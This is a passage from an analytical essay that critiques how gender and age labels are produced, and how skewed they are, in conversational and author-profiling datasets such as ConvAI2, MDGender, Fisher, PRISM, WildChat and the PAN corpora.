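Here t₁ to tₙ are the numbers for the text and l₁ to lₙ are the numbers for the label. Suppose each list had only two numbers. If the text were (2, 1), "TO:masculine" were (1, 0) and "TO:feminine" were (0, 1), the scores would be 2 and 1, so the classifier would choose "TO:masculine". Training adjusts the numbers so that the correct label gets the highest score more often. One version of the classifier handles all three roles and ranks the ABOUT, TO and AS labels separately.

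More than 80% of the Wikipedia paragraphs are about men. To keep the classifier from learning this imbalance and favouring "male", the researchers repeated examples from the smaller groups until each group appeared equally often, a method called *balanced sampling*.

Many utterances had no AS or TO label. The researchers gave each of these a random one, male or female, and changed it between passes through the data. They wanted the classifier to learn that a text without clues is equally likely to have either label. But random labels also weaken real clues. Suppose that, among ConvAI2 utterances about football with a known speaker, 60% came from male characters. For every such utterance there are about two with an unknown speaker, and half of those get a male label by chance. Only 53% of all the football utterances would then be labeled male.

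The researchers filled in missing ABOUT labels with the predictions of another classifier, which they had trained on the four datasets with known ABOUT labels. Hugging Face displays some of these predictions for ConvAI2. With only male and female as options, the classifier gave a 96% probability that "i'm great enjoying the football season" is about a man and a 73% probability that "do you have any pets ?" is about a woman. Neither utterance is about a third person. For a speaker's memories of their mother singing, it gave "female" a probability of only 58%.

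A version with a neutral option still labelled the football line male. A male share calculated for ConvAI2 from these labels would partly measure how often people mention football and rock music.

The software for downloading the labels contains another error. Its code, which lists Dinan and colleagues as the creators of the data, loads Image Chat's test file as the training set and the training file as the set for adjusting programs during development. A researcher who trained a program on the mislabeled training set would use 9,997 examples instead of 338,180.

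### Words that appear more often with one gender

Dinan and colleagues also looked for the words that Wikipedia uses more often in biographies of men or of women. For each word, they calculated

P(word | gender) / P(word)

The ratio divides a word's share of all words in texts about one gender by its share of all words in the whole collection. If "pregnant" made up 6 of every 100,000 words in biographies of women and 1 of every 100,000 overall, its ratio for women would be 6. A ratio of 1 means the word is as common in texts about that gender as in the whole collection.

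The researchers calculated a ratio for each verb, adjective and adverb that appears at least 500 times. The words with the highest ratios for women include "pregnant", "blonde", "sexy", "kissing" and "cooking". Those for men include the stereotypical "presiding" and "oversee", but also "akin", "weird" and "hotly", which don't fit any obvious stereotype.

The size of the groups may explain why the list for men is so odd. A word's overall share is an average across the groups, weighted by their size, so a group's ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the group's share of the text. If men have 10 million of the 12 million paragraphs and women have 1 million, and paragraphs are about equally long, the highest possible ratio is 1.2 for men and 12 for women. A word that appears only in biographies of men would get 1.2, barely more than a word with no connection to gender, so chance differences could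 decide which words come first. Dividing a word's share in men's biographies by its share in women's would avoid this limit.

The list for women also contains "steamed", "towed" and "aground". English writers often call a ship "she", and ships have names, so the program almost certainly counted some ships as women. The neutral list is largely made up of words such as "volcanic", "glacial" and "forested", which suggests that most of the "neutral biographies" are about places.

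### How often the classifier is right

Because many of the training labels were unreliable, Dinan and colleagues collected a separate test set, MDGender. Pairs of crowdworkers adopted personas with a stated gender and chatted about a Wikipedia biography. Other workers then rewrote each utterance so that most people would guess a particular gender for the speaker, the listener or the person discussed. For example, "How are you doing today Jahsim?" became a question to "Mr. Jahsim". The test set has 2,345 rewritten utterances, split about equally among the three roles and between male and female.

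The figures below are average accuracies for the male and female utterances, in per cent. Always giving the same answer would score 50.

| Classifier trained on | ABOUT | TO | AS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABOUT labels only | 70.4 | 44.4 | 67.8 |
| TO labels only | 50.1 | 49.4 | 50.4 |
| AS labels only | 47.0 | 57.3 | 78.2 |
| All three | 62.6 | 78.3 | 72.2 |

The paper reports an overall average of 67.13% for the last classifier, and Hugging Face repeats it, but the classifier's three scores average 71.0%. The averages printed for the other three classifiers are correct, so this one is probably a mistake.

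The table only partly supports Dinan and colleagues' conclusion that classifiers trained on one role can't handle the others, which they take as a sign that gender appears differently in each. The classifier trained on ABOUT labels got 67.8% on AS without training on any AS labels. The one trained on TO labels failed even on TO because it predicted "male" almost every time, so its failure on the other roles is weak evidence that the roles differ. The main evidence that they do is the AS classifier, which did well on its own role and poorly on the other two.

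The researchers also tested the classifier for all three roles on the datasets it had learned from. It scored 76% to 77% on Wikipedia, Funpedia and Wizard, where it also had to recognise neutral texts, so random guessing would score 33%. On ConvAI2, it scored 54.83% for AS and 53.63% for TO, close to the 50% expected by chance. It labelled 66% of the female characters' utterances as female, but also 56% of the male characters'. It did only slightly better on LIGHT and OpenSubtitles, scoring between 57% and 60%.

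One reason may be that a single line of small talk contains too little information. *Listener's Social Identity Matters in Personalised Response Generation* (Chen, Zheng and Du, 2020) studied replies by real users of the Chinese social network Weibo, whose gender is recorded in the data. Its classifier received twenty replies at a time. Within each set, the speakers all shared a gender, and so did the listeners. The classifier identified the speakers' gender with an F1 score of 0.85 (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1). Pooling replies makes a large difference to accuracy. If each reply independently pointed to the right gender 61% of the time, a majority vote over twenty would be right about 84% of the time.

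Chen and colleagues also found that the listener's gender affects what people write. Their best classifier scored 0.68 at identifying both genders, as in "a woman replying to a man". With random guesses for the listener's gender, it would have scored about 0.43. Much of the difference was in topic. Women discussed celebrities and shopping with other women but rarely with men, and men who wrote to other men mentioned phone brands and countries. A simple classifier based only on which words occurred did almost as well as the more complex ones.

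ConvAI2's low scores may have other causes. Its crowdworkers were playing characters and may not have changed their style to suit a character's gender. The random labels for two thirds of the utterances probably lowered the scores too.

### From accuracy to bias

Dinan and colleagues define bias by how well a classifier can guess gender without openly gendered words. The MDGender scores can't measure this because the workers added such words. If a classifier guesses correctly by recognising "Mr.", its success doesn't reveal any bias.

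Some of the rewrites also mark the gender of the wrong person. One worker had to make a beekeeper named Alexsandro sound like a woman, and added "How about you ma'am?" The worker was certain that readers would take the speaker for a woman, but "ma'am" refers to the listener.

Other rewrites, such as one that makes a chef an "nfl player" as well, rely on a worker's idea of how men and women talk. According to Dinan and colleagues, 67.38% of the workers were men, 18.34% were women, 0.21% were non-binary and the rest didn't want to say. These percentages exactly match 1,580, 430, 5 and 330 of the 2,345 utterances, so they are probably shares of utterances, not of people. Either way, men wrote most of the test set, presumably including many of the lines meant to sound like a woman's.

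Recent evidence suggests that the choice of judges also matters. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *A Cracked Mirror*, asked 1,060 American adults to chat with language models instructed to act more or less masculine or feminine. They then rated each model from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine). Models told to be neither averaged 2.73, slightly on the masculine side. Women gave more masculine ratings than men did, except at the extremes.

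Topics also influenced the ratings. One participant rated a "very feminine" model as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts and sounded "like my husband or brother". People who label a speaker's gender from text may therefore use the same stereotypes that a bias study is meant to detect.

A test on Wikipedia comes closer to the definition. Dinan and colleagues trained a new classifier on Wikipedia alone, and its accuracy was 81.82%. Accuracy fell to 78.63% when they removed the words on a gendered word list, and to 73.28% when they also removed names. More than half of the drop came from neutral pages. The classifier still correctly classified 82% of the paragraphs about men and 83% of those about women.

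So Wikipedia's biographies of men and women differ in more than pronouns and names. Some of the remaining difference may come from words that the list missed, and some surely comes from occupation. The most "masculine" biographies were mostly about composers and conductors, and many of the most "feminine" ones were about actresses. A classifier can predict that a conductor is male because most famous conductors have been men, even if Wikipedia describes male and female conductors in the same way. Comparing men and women within one profession would separate the effect of occupation from the way writers describe people, but the masking test doesn't do this.

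Low classifier accuracy doesn't rule out bias either. Accuracy depends on how many utterances contain a clue to gender, whether harmless or insulting, so it would hardly change if one in every hundred utterances in ConvAI2 contained a demeaning remark about women.

The difficulty grows when researchers apply the classifier to text without gender labels. Dinan and colleagues used it on safe and offensive utterances. Among the offensive ones to which it gave a gender, it labelled 65% as spoken by men, compared with 42% of the safe ones. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the researchers didn't compare the labels with the writers' actual gender. Men may have written more of the offensive lines, or the classifier may associate swearing with men. The researchers also used the classifier's labels to steer a chatbot's output, so the chatbot would learn the classifier's associations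 along with any real differences.

Researchers can avoid this problem when they know who took part. Banerjee and colleagues collected 51,278 questions from 888 videos of practice interviews for the Indian civil service, with 581 male and 307 female candidates. Gender equality was the topic of 4.19% of the questions women were asked and 1.43% of those men were asked. Most other differences were small. Foreign policy, for instance, accounted for 4.92% of the questions to men and 4.10% of those to women.

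This skew is in the TO role, the gender of the person being addressed. Prejudice may not explain all of it, since interviewers may have been following up on a candidate's education or interests. But the interviewers were questioning real women and men, so the listener's gender didn't have to be predicted by a classifier.

### Non-binary people and the neutral label

Dinan and colleagues present the neutral label as a way to go beyond two genders, but it groups non-binary people with non-human things such as magic trees and, judging by the word list, volcanoes. Counting "they" adds to the confusion because the word usually refers to several people. A classifier trained on this group would learn to recognise descriptions of landscapes. Testing on MDGender can't reveal this problem because all its labels are male or female. The researchers acknowledge that other gender identities matter, but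 argue that studying them needs more care than untrained crowdworkers can provide.

Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) reviewed 304 papers for *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* and found that most treated gender as binary. Grammar is sometimes part of the reason. *WMT24 Test Suite* (2024), a test of how translation systems handle the gender of speakers and listeners, includes only men and women, partly because its target languages have only masculine and feminine forms for people.

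Language models now make finer labels practical. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) used GPT-4 to label the person in a description as male, female, "they/them" or neither. GPT-4 was instructed to ignore names, to use "they/them" only for a single person, and to label anything that isn't human as "neither". These rules would separate non-human subjects, such as volcanoes, from non-binary people, although someone whose pronoun is "she" may also be non-binary.

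Another improvement is to let a program label doubtful cases "unknown". *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method for German texts about invented people that determines gender once by word count and once with a language model, and uses "unknown" if the two results differ. Two of the researchers checked 240 texts by hand and found that 95% of the labels were right, but only 77% of the "unknown" ones. Dinan and colleagues published no comparable check of their labels for Wizard or Funpedia.

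These methods work because a text often states the gender of the person discussed. They help much less with the AS label. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), the language model Llama 3.1 predicted the gender of real authors without any training for the task. Its F1 score was 0.494, compared with 0.495 for random guessing.

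## The recorded gender and age of people who produce conversation data

The most direct way to learn the gender and age of the speakers in a corpus is to ask them. Their answers don't depend on a word list, a persona or a classifier's prediction. But self-reports can mislead, because some participants don't answer, those who do may differ from the rest, and a few people may have produced much of the text.

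### Comparing a corpus with a population

If 10% of a corpus's speakers are 55 or older, that would be a lot for a collection of student conversations and very little for a cross-section of American adults. Judging the figure requires a reference population. For each age group, a researcher can then calculate

representation ratio = share of the corpus / share of the population

A ratio of 1 means the group is as common in the corpus as in the population, and 0.5 means it is half as common.

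The Fisher corpus is a good example because it records the age of nearly every speaker. It contains 10,950 telephone calls in American English, each up to ten minutes long, between strangers on a set topic. The Linguistic Data Consortium, an American organisation that collects recordings and texts for researchers, recorded the calls around 2003 and aimed, among other things, for a representative spread of ages. *"Dyadosyncrasy", Idiosyncrasy and Demographic Factors in Turn-Taking* (Cavalcanti and Skantze, 2025) gives the shares in the second column below. The third column is based on the 2000 United States census and leaves out children under 16 because Fisher has none.

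| Age | Share of Fisher speakers (%) | Share of US population aged 16 and over (%) | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 22.5 | 16.2 | 1.4 |
| 25–34 | 29.4 | 18.4 | 1.6 |
| 35–44 | 22.4 | 20.8 | 1.1 |
| 45–54 | 15.8 | 17.3 | 0.9 |
| 55 and over | 9.5 | 27.3 | 0.35 |

People aged 55 and over are about a third as common in Fisher as in the population. The three youngest age groups' combined share of speakers is about 19 percentage points higher than in the census. The gender skew is much smaller, with women making up 56% of speakers compared with about 52% of American adults in 2000.

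These percentages probably describe sides of calls rather than people. Fisher has 11,684 speakers, who took part in up to four calls each, and Cavalcanti and Skantze count a speaker once for every call. If older people made fewer calls than younger ones, their share of the speakers would be higher than 9.5%, but still well below 27%. Speakers aged 55 and over account for about 2,080 of the 21,900 call sides, so even if each of them had made only one call, they would be 18% of the speakers.

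The census is the right comparison for a corpus meant to represent Americans in general, but some corpora are skewed on purpose. For *SeniorTalk*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded 202 Chinese speakers aged 75 to 85 in 101 conversations, about 55 hours of speech, because speech software often works badly for very old people. They list twelve earlier corpora of older speakers, of which seven have people reading aloud and only one, a three-hour Korean collection, consists of conversations. Two of the Mandarin corpora include people as young as 55.

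SeniorTalk's gender split is best compared with that of Chinese people aged 75 to 85. The abstract describes a "strategic balance" across gender, region and age, but the paper lists 69 men and 131 women, which is two people short of its total of 202 speakers. Chen and colleagues explain that women were easier to recruit, probably because they live longer. They later blame the imbalance for some of their software's errors in telling speakers apart, but they give the ratio as one woman to three men, even though women outnumber men in the dataset.

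### How conversation changes with age

How much an age skew matters depends partly on how differently older and younger people talk. Cavalcanti and Skantze measured the time between speakers' turns in the Fisher corpus, counting it as negative when the second person started before the first had finished. The average was 0.3 seconds. Older people started speaking slightly sooner than younger people, and women slightly sooner than men.

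Age explained only 1.3% of the variation in timing and sex only 3.2%. In a model that also accounted for who was talking to whom, each explained less than 1%, while the pairing explained about 41%. Two people in the same call had more similar timing than one person in two different calls. The shortage of older speakers in Fisher would therefore do little harm, on average, to a voice assistant that learned from it when to speak.

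Age affects word choice more than gender does. Two studies use the spoken part of the British National Corpus 2014, which consists of informal conversations, mostly among small groups, recorded by members of the public. Tang (2025), in *Aged to Perfection*, reports that its speakers range in age from 2 to 91. The median age is 34, and half of the speakers are between 22 and 55. Speakers also come disproportionately from the higher social grades and have more education than average, so the sample would still be unrepresentative of Britain if the ages were balanced.

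Age groups can differ in how much speech they contribute as well as in how many speakers they have. Jansen, Sinclair and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Age-Related Linguistic Patterns in Dialogue*, selected conversations between two people of the same age group. In these conversations, speakers aged 19 to 29 produced 138,662 utterances and speakers aged 50 and over produced 33,641, a ratio of about four to one, even though the older group combines five age brackets and the younger group is only one. Part of the ratio may come from the selection, since young people who record a chat may be more likely to be talking to someone their own age.

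Jansen and colleagues then balanced the sample by randomly discarding about three quarters of the younger group's utterances, which left the two groups equal. This is reasonable for training a classifier, but anyone who saw only the resulting dataset would conclude that the corpus had as much speech from people over 50 as from people in their twenties.

Several classifiers were trained to guess from a single utterance whether the speaker belonged to the younger or the older group. The best, a version of BERT, was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A much simpler program that only looked at sequences of up to three words was right 72% of the time, which suggests that most of the usable clues are individual words and short phrases. The strongest clues for younger speakers included "um", "cool", "like", "cute", "uni" and "massive". Those for older speakers included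 "yes", "you know", "wonderful", "right", "shed" and "pain".

About a fifth of the utterances were misclassified by both programs. These averaged 6 words, compared with 14 for the utterances that both classified correctly. Many were replies such as "yeah" or "really?", which people of all ages use.

The 73% probably overstates how much age shows in conversation. Jansen and colleagues left out everyone between 30 and 49, whose age would be hardest to guess. They also divided the utterances at random into training and test sets, apparently without keeping each conversation in one set. If two older speakers talked about a shed, the classifier could learn to associate "shed" with older speakers from some of their utterances and then use the word to classify the rest. "Building" and "Chinese", which are also on the list for older speakers, look like topics of particular conversations.

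Tang's classifiers had a harder task but more text. They put each speaker into one of five age groups, from children to people aged 56 and over, based on everything that person said. The best classifier was right for 73% of speakers. A better baseline than random guessing (20%) is about 40%, the score of two classifiers that evidently gave every speaker the same label. All the reported scores are consistent with a test set of 106 speakers, which would make the margin of error about eight percentage points.

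Most mistakes were between neighbouring groups, such as teenagers and young adults. Tang concludes that language changes gradually over a lifetime, without sharp boundaries between generations. The average utterance grows from about 6 words among children to about 10 among adults, with no significant difference between men and women. Children typically talk about "mummy" and "chocolate", adults about "email" and "business", and the oldest speakers about "church", "television" and "hospital".

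Some of these differences come from growing older, and others from having been born earlier. People probably stop talking about "uni" a while after they leave, but a 25-year-old who says "massive" may still say it at 70. Researchers can't separate the two effects using recordings from one short period. Tang dates the recordings to 2012–2014, and Jansen and colleagues date them to 2012–2016. The distinction matters for anyone who uses an old corpus, because a system trained on how 70-year-olds talked in 2014 may not suit people who are 70 in 2026.

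### The crowdworkers behind the chat datasets

The papers that introduced ConvAI2, Wizard of Wikipedia and LIGHT describe in detail the tasks of the workers who wrote the dialogues, but they don't seem to report the workers' gender or age. This makes it impossible to calculate a representation ratio for any of the three datasets.

The closest evidence comes from MDGender, the test set that Dinan and colleagues collected in 2020, in which men wrote about two thirds of the utterances. Those workers had a different task and may have been different people, so the figure may not hold for the older datasets. ConvAI2 assigned personas to its workers at random, so if two thirds of the workers were men, men would have written about two thirds of the female characters' lines.

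Ages are missing for the characters as well as the workers. Dinan and colleagues asked annotators to label the gender of each ConvAI2 persona but not its age, and the papers that introduced the dataset contain no count of the ages that personas state. A search for phrases such as "I am 32 years old" would easily give a rough count, but it would have to exclude "my son is 10 years old", and someone would have to decide whether "I am retired" counts as an age. Personas that state an age may also be unrepresentative, since writers are more likely to mention age for a grandmother or a schoolchild than for someone about their own age.

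Even a perfect count would describe invented characters rather than the workers who play them. A 25-year-old playing a grandmother can easily mention grandchildren and a garden, but may not think to reflect the British corpus findings by saying "wonderful" more often and "like" less.

### The people who train current assistants

Companies train today's assistants partly on human feedback. People write prompts, read two or more replies and mark the ones they prefer, and training then makes replies like those more likely. A gender or age skew among these people can therefore affect an assistant through both the prompts they write and the replies they prefer.

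The most lopsided group on record is the contributors to OpenAssistant, a public project in which volunteers wrote both the user's messages and the assistant's replies, and ranked the replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes the resulting dataset of 161,443 messages. In a survey of contributors, 89.1% of respondents were male, and the median age was 26.

Only 270 of the more than 13,500 volunteers answered the survey. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the larger concern is who chose to answer. The organisers announced the survey on the project's channel on Discord, a chat platform, and they acknowledge that active members were more likely to see it and respond. But if half the volunteers had been women, men would have had to respond at eight times the rate of women to produce this result, so uneven response is unlikely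 to explain the whole gap.

A small number of volunteers also wrote a large part of the dataset. These volunteers were probably also the most likely to answer the survey, so it may describe the people behind most of the messages better than it describes the volunteers as a whole. The organisers suggest that assigning contributors a topic, such as a random Wikipedia page, could reduce some of the bias. Assigned topics would change what a group of young men talks about, but not how they talk or which replies they prefer.

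Paid contributors have been more evenly divided by gender. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people from 38 countries, most of whom then chatted with 21 language models and rated the replies. The paper compares these participants with those in earlier feedback studies, including one by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, two from Anthropic (by Bai and colleagues and by Ganguli and colleagues), and *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which describes DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. The table combines some of the paper's age groups.

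| Study | People who gave their details | Male (%) | Under 35 (%) | 55 or over (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 28 | 53.6 | 46.4 | 0 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 19 | 47.4 | 73.7 | 5.3 |
| Sparrow | 533 | 45.0 | 48.0 | 12.0 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 115 | 47.0 | 25.2 | 15.6 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 50.5 | 50.1 | 20.2 |

All five groups are fairly close to half male, but older people are scarce in each of them. Even in PRISM they make up 20%, compared with 27% of Americans aged 16 and over in 2000, and the American population has aged since then. PRISM's participants come from many countries, so no single census matches them exactly, but Kirk and colleagues agree that the group is younger than it should be. They recruited everyone through one crowdwork platform, Prolific, which they note limits the study to active internet users who choose to do such tasks for money.

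The oldest studies rest on very few people. OpenAI had 40 contributors, but only 19 answered the demographic survey, so the 5.3% aged 55 or over is one person. Nobody was 55 or over in Anthropic's group of 28, who supplied more than 80% of that study's feedback. Both groups were so small that adding five people over 55 would have changed the age distribution substantially.

Self-reports occasionally need interpretation too. Kirk and colleagues let participants describe their gender in their own words, and three did. One complained about the question before stating that he was male, and the researchers recorded him as male. They assigned a self-described answer to a standard category only when it was very clear, and recorded the others as "prefer not to say".

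A group's makeup can also change when participants drop out between studies. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports on a follow-up with 530 of the original participants. The follow-up group was less skewed toward the young, although the paper calls the two age distributions similar. The share of people aged 55 and over rose from 20% to 26%, and the share under 35 fell from 50% to 42%. If both sets of figures use the ages from the original survey, 49% of those aged 55 to 64 came back, compared with 27% of those aged 18 to 24.

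Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tried to balance their contributors in advance. Their Community Alignment Dataset contains 233,319 comparisons between replies, made by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each country, they assembled a subset of contributors balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. These subsets contain 2,215 people in total, so using the whole dataset adds nearly 1,400 others and loses the balance. The researchers avoid calling even the subsets "representative" because they didn't match them on education or region.

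The same study found a limit to what balance among contributors can achieve. The researchers asked 15,000 people in the five countries to choose between replies that expressed different values, such as religious and secular ones, and compared their choices with 21 language models' replies to the same prompts. In English, the models' replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model generated four replies to a prompt, usually none expressed traditional values. Contributors can't choose a reply they aren't shown, so if older people wanted a different kind of answer from younger ones, recruiting more older people would help only if some of the replies were of that kind.

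### Chat logs without ages or genders

Feedback studies pay people to talk to a model, and those people may not talk as they would at home. Logs of ordinary use avoid this problem but usually contain less information about the users. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to share their conversations, and collected a million of them. They say they added "demographic data", but this consists of the user's state, country and hashed IP address, and does not include age or gender. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses a larger release, with conversations up to July 2025, and lists the same kinds of information.

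WildChat doesn't even show how many people produced its conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) explains that users didn't need an account, so conversations can be linked only by a scrambled IP address. A family or a university may share an address, and one person may use several. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed addresses that looked shared, such as those that appeared in more than three countries. It removed only 3,099 addresses, but they accounted for 677,000 conversations, an average of more than 200 each. The study treats the remaining 1.8 million addresses as users, but warns that results about individual users need caution.

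A classifier could guess each user's gender from their messages, but its guesses would have all the problems of imputed labels. Asking users is more reliable. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of four countries, participants exported their ChatGPT histories and stated their age and gender. Men made up 77.2% of participants in India and 75.7% in Pakistan, but women made up 55.3% in Brazil.

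These people came from Clickworker, a crowdwork platform, and were paid for their histories. The percentages therefore reflect who uses ChatGPT in a country, who works on the platform, and who is willing to sell private conversations. Still, the large difference between Brazil and India is a reason not to assume any particular gender balance for WildChat, whose users come from many countries.

### How many Reddit comments come from people over 35

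Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) report in *AI-human hybrid conversations* that users over 35 wrote 5.90% of the comments in a Reddit dataset. They selected about five million comments on entertainment, gaming, relationships and technology from PANDORA, a collection of comments by 10,295 users. They used the data to invent characters for AI agents to play in online discussions.

Chakraborty and colleagues calculated the 5.90% share only from comments by the roughly 2,300 users (22%) who declared their age. Some of these users put it in a "flair", a short tag that appears next to their name, and others mentioned it in a comment. The figure would hold for all five million comments only if people over 35 were as likely to declare their age as younger people, and wrote as many comments if they did.

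There is little reason to expect the PANDORA users whose ages are known to have the same age distribution as the rest. A teenager in a forum about relationships may give an age in the first line, while a 50-year-old in a forum about video games may prefer not to mention it. People over 35 wrote 5.9% of the comments by users with known ages. Suppose that those users wrote a quarter of all comments, and that people over 35 wrote 15% of the rest. The over-35 share of all comments would then be 0.25 × 5.9% + 0.75 × 15%, or about 13%, more than twice the published figure. PANDORA also isn't a cross-section of Reddit, because about 9,000 of its users had declared a result from the Myers-Briggs personality test, which most people on Reddit presumably never do.

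The paper's gender figures, by contrast, come from a classifier that predicted gender from users' text. About 3,200 users had declared a gender, but Chakraborty and colleagues used the predictions, which were available for everyone. By these predictions, women wrote 22.38% of all the comments, but only 4.29% of those on gaming and 3.00% of those on technology. The researchers are careful to call these users "female-attributed". If the classifier associates talk about graphics cards with men, it will label some women who post about technology as men, and the 3.00% will be too low. Comparing the predicted and declared genders within each topic would reveal such an error, provided the classifier wasn't trained on the same users.

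## How the PAN corpora label gender and age, and where their skews lie

The organisers of the PAN contests needed the gender and age group of a very large number of writers, most of whom they could not ask. In 2013 they used labels from social-media sites. In 2014 they worked out the gender and age of bloggers and Twitter users from LinkedIn, and in 2015 they used what Twitter users reported about themselves. Each year they chose equal numbers of women and men, so the corpora can't show how many women write online. The age groups are much less balanced.

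### Three age classes with gaps between them

The 2013 contest sorted authors into 10s (13–17), 20s (23–27) and 30s (33–47). The label "30s" is a little misleading, since more than half of that range is over 39. These limits come from PAN's task page, but Bevendorff (2020), a later summary of the contests, puts the top of the oldest group at 48. The corpus contains nobody aged 18–22, 28–32, or 50 or older.

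The organisers took the classes from an earlier study of blogs. The gaps between the age classes make the task easier, because a program never has to distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Jansen and colleagues simplified their task in the same way by leaving out everyone between 30 and 49. But a program trained on the 2013 corpus cannot classify a 20-year-old correctly, and its score on the contest's test set does not measure how it handles people of that age.

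Gollub, Potthast and colleagues (2013), in *Recent Trends in Digital Text Forensics and its Evaluation*, give the number of authors in each class. These are the training sets:

| Age class | English authors | Share (%) | Spanish authors | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10s (13–17) | 17,200 | 7.3 | 2,500 | 3.3 |
| 20s (23–27) | 85,800 | 36.3 | 42,600 | 56.1 |
| 30s (33–47) | 133,600 | 56.5 | 30,800 | 40.6 |
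| Total | 236,600 | 100 | 75,900 | 100 |

Every age class is exactly half male and half female, but the organisers left the classes unequal in size. Per year of age, people in their mid-twenties are the most heavily represented group in both languages. The English training set has about 17,200 authors per year of age in their twenties, 8,900 in the oldest class and 3,400 among teenagers. The English corpus seems to lean toward people over 30 mostly because the oldest class covers fifteen years of age and the other two cover five each.

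These may be counts of files, not people. Gollub and colleagues describe them as counts of authors, but they limited each file to 1,000 words and split the work of anyone who had written more into several files. If the counts are of files, a few prolific writers could supply a good part of a class, and equal numbers of male and female files wouldn't guarantee equal numbers of men and women.

The English training set also includes 189 conversations from sexual predators or from adults talking about sex. The organisers counted them when they equalised the genders. In the 20s class, for example, each gender totals 42,900, with 42,828 authors and 72 of these conversations for men, and 42,875 authors and 25 conversations for women. None of the conversations is in the 10s class, so a man who pretended to be 14 was presumably labelled with his real age.

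For everyone else, the labels are only as accurate as the information on the site. Rangel and colleagues, in their overview of the 2014 contest, accept that self-reported details probably add some noise, but argue that this reflects the data realistically available. A 15-year-old who claims to be 25 to get an account would be put in the wrong class, but a 45-year-old who claims to be 35 on a site for meeting people would still be in the right one, because the class is wide enough to include both ages.

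### Five classes, without teenagers under 18

In 2014 the organisers replaced the three classes with five: 18–24, 25–34, 35–49, 50–64, and 65 and over. The new classes closed the gaps between age ranges and added older people, but excluded everyone under 18.

The PAN organizers describe the 2014 social-media texts as a selection from the 2013 corpus. The texts can't all have come from the published version of that corpus, because the 2014 English training set has 1,838 authors aged 50–64 and the published corpus has nobody that old. The organizers probably drew on the larger collection they had used to build the 2013 corpus.

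They kept only authors whose posts averaged more than 100 words, then read the texts and removed profiles that looked fake, such as those of people who repeatedly advertised the same product and teenagers who shared poetry or homework. Teenagers who post homework aren't fake, but a study of style has good reason to exclude them because the words may well be someone else's. The length rule is harder to defend as a way of finding typical writers. If young people write shorter posts, the rule removes more of them and keeps those who write unusually long posts for their age.

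### From a LinkedIn page to an age and a gender

For the blogs and tweets, the organisers searched LinkedIn for public profiles that listed a blog or Twitter account. They checked that the blog or account existed, was in English or Spanish, and belonged to one identifiable person. They dropped an organisation's account unless they were sure who wrote it.

This first step leaves out people who aren't on LinkedIn or who keep their Twitter account separate from their work, including nearly everyone who tweets under a pseudonym. People who tweet under their real names, where an employer is likely to read it, may also write more carefully than others their age.

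The organisers then labelled age. A few profiles gave a date of birth, but for most, the organisers used the year the person had started a degree, according to the table below. The last column, which isn't theirs, shows how old someone who started at 18 would have been in 2013.

| Start of degree | Age label | Age in 2013 after starting at 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 or later | 18–24 | 25 or younger |
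| 1997–2006 | 25–34 | 25–34 |
| 1982–1996 | 35–49 | 35–49 |
| 1967–1981 | 50–64 | 50–64 |
| 1966 or earlier | 65+ | 65 or older |

The year 2006 appears in two rows, so a person who started then could get either label. The first row should probably begin at 2007, since the other limits fit annotation in 2013. However, Rangel and colleagues state in the 2016 overview that the annotation took place in 2014. Someone who started at 18 in 1997 would turn 35 that year, but the table puts them in the 25–34 class.

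A difference of one year matters little, but late starters are a bigger problem. A person who began a degree at 30 in 2008 was 35 in 2013, but the table puts them in the 18–24 class, two classes too young. People who list only a master's degree or a return to university in middle age are also labelled too young. Few people start a degree long before 18, so nearly all the large errors make authors younger than they are, and some of those in the youngest class are probably older.

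This step excludes people who never went to university, unless they published a date of birth. The organisers also discarded anyone whose education was unclear. In most countries this must remove a larger share of older people than of younger ones, because fewer older people have degrees. The older authors who remain are unusual for their generation, both in their education and in being on LinkedIn, and a program will learn from them how people over 65 write.

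Finally, the organisers inferred gender from each person's name and photograph, again discarding unclear cases. The corpus therefore includes only people whose name and photograph the organisers found easy to classify. Non-binary people are either excluded or labelled male or female. A trans woman whose profile still has an old name and photograph may also be excluded, but if she is included, she is likely to be labelled male.

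Two people annotated each profile independently, and a third settled any disagreements. This should catch careless mistakes, such as misreading a date, but not errors about late starters, because both annotators would look up the same year in the same table. The overviews don't report how often the annotators disagreed or how many profiles they discarded at each step.

### Keeping men and women equal

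Half of the Twitter authors are women. The organisers built the Twitter collection with RepLab, a contest about monitoring reputations online, and annotated 131 profiles for it from fields such as energy, banking and the car industry. Some came from a public relations firm's list of influential people. They report that balancing the list was difficult because influential authors in these fields tend to be men aged 35–49.

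If men were easy to find among influential bankers and women were not, some of the women may have come from other fields. A program could then score well on gender by learning to tell bankers from non-bankers. The overview does not break down occupations by gender, so readers cannot check whether this happened.

Keeping the genders equal also seems to have reduced the number of authors in the corpus. For the 2016 contest, the organisers merged the 2014 training and test sets and removed users who had since deleted their accounts or made them private. The second column below adds up the two English sets from 2014.

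| Age | English authors in 2014 | English authors in 2016 | Share in 2016 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 32 | 26 | 6.1 |
| 25–34 | 144 | 136 | 31.8 |
| 35–49 | 188 | 182 | 42.5 |
| 50–64 | 86 | 78 | 18.2 |
| 65+ | 10 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Total | 460 | 428 | 100 |

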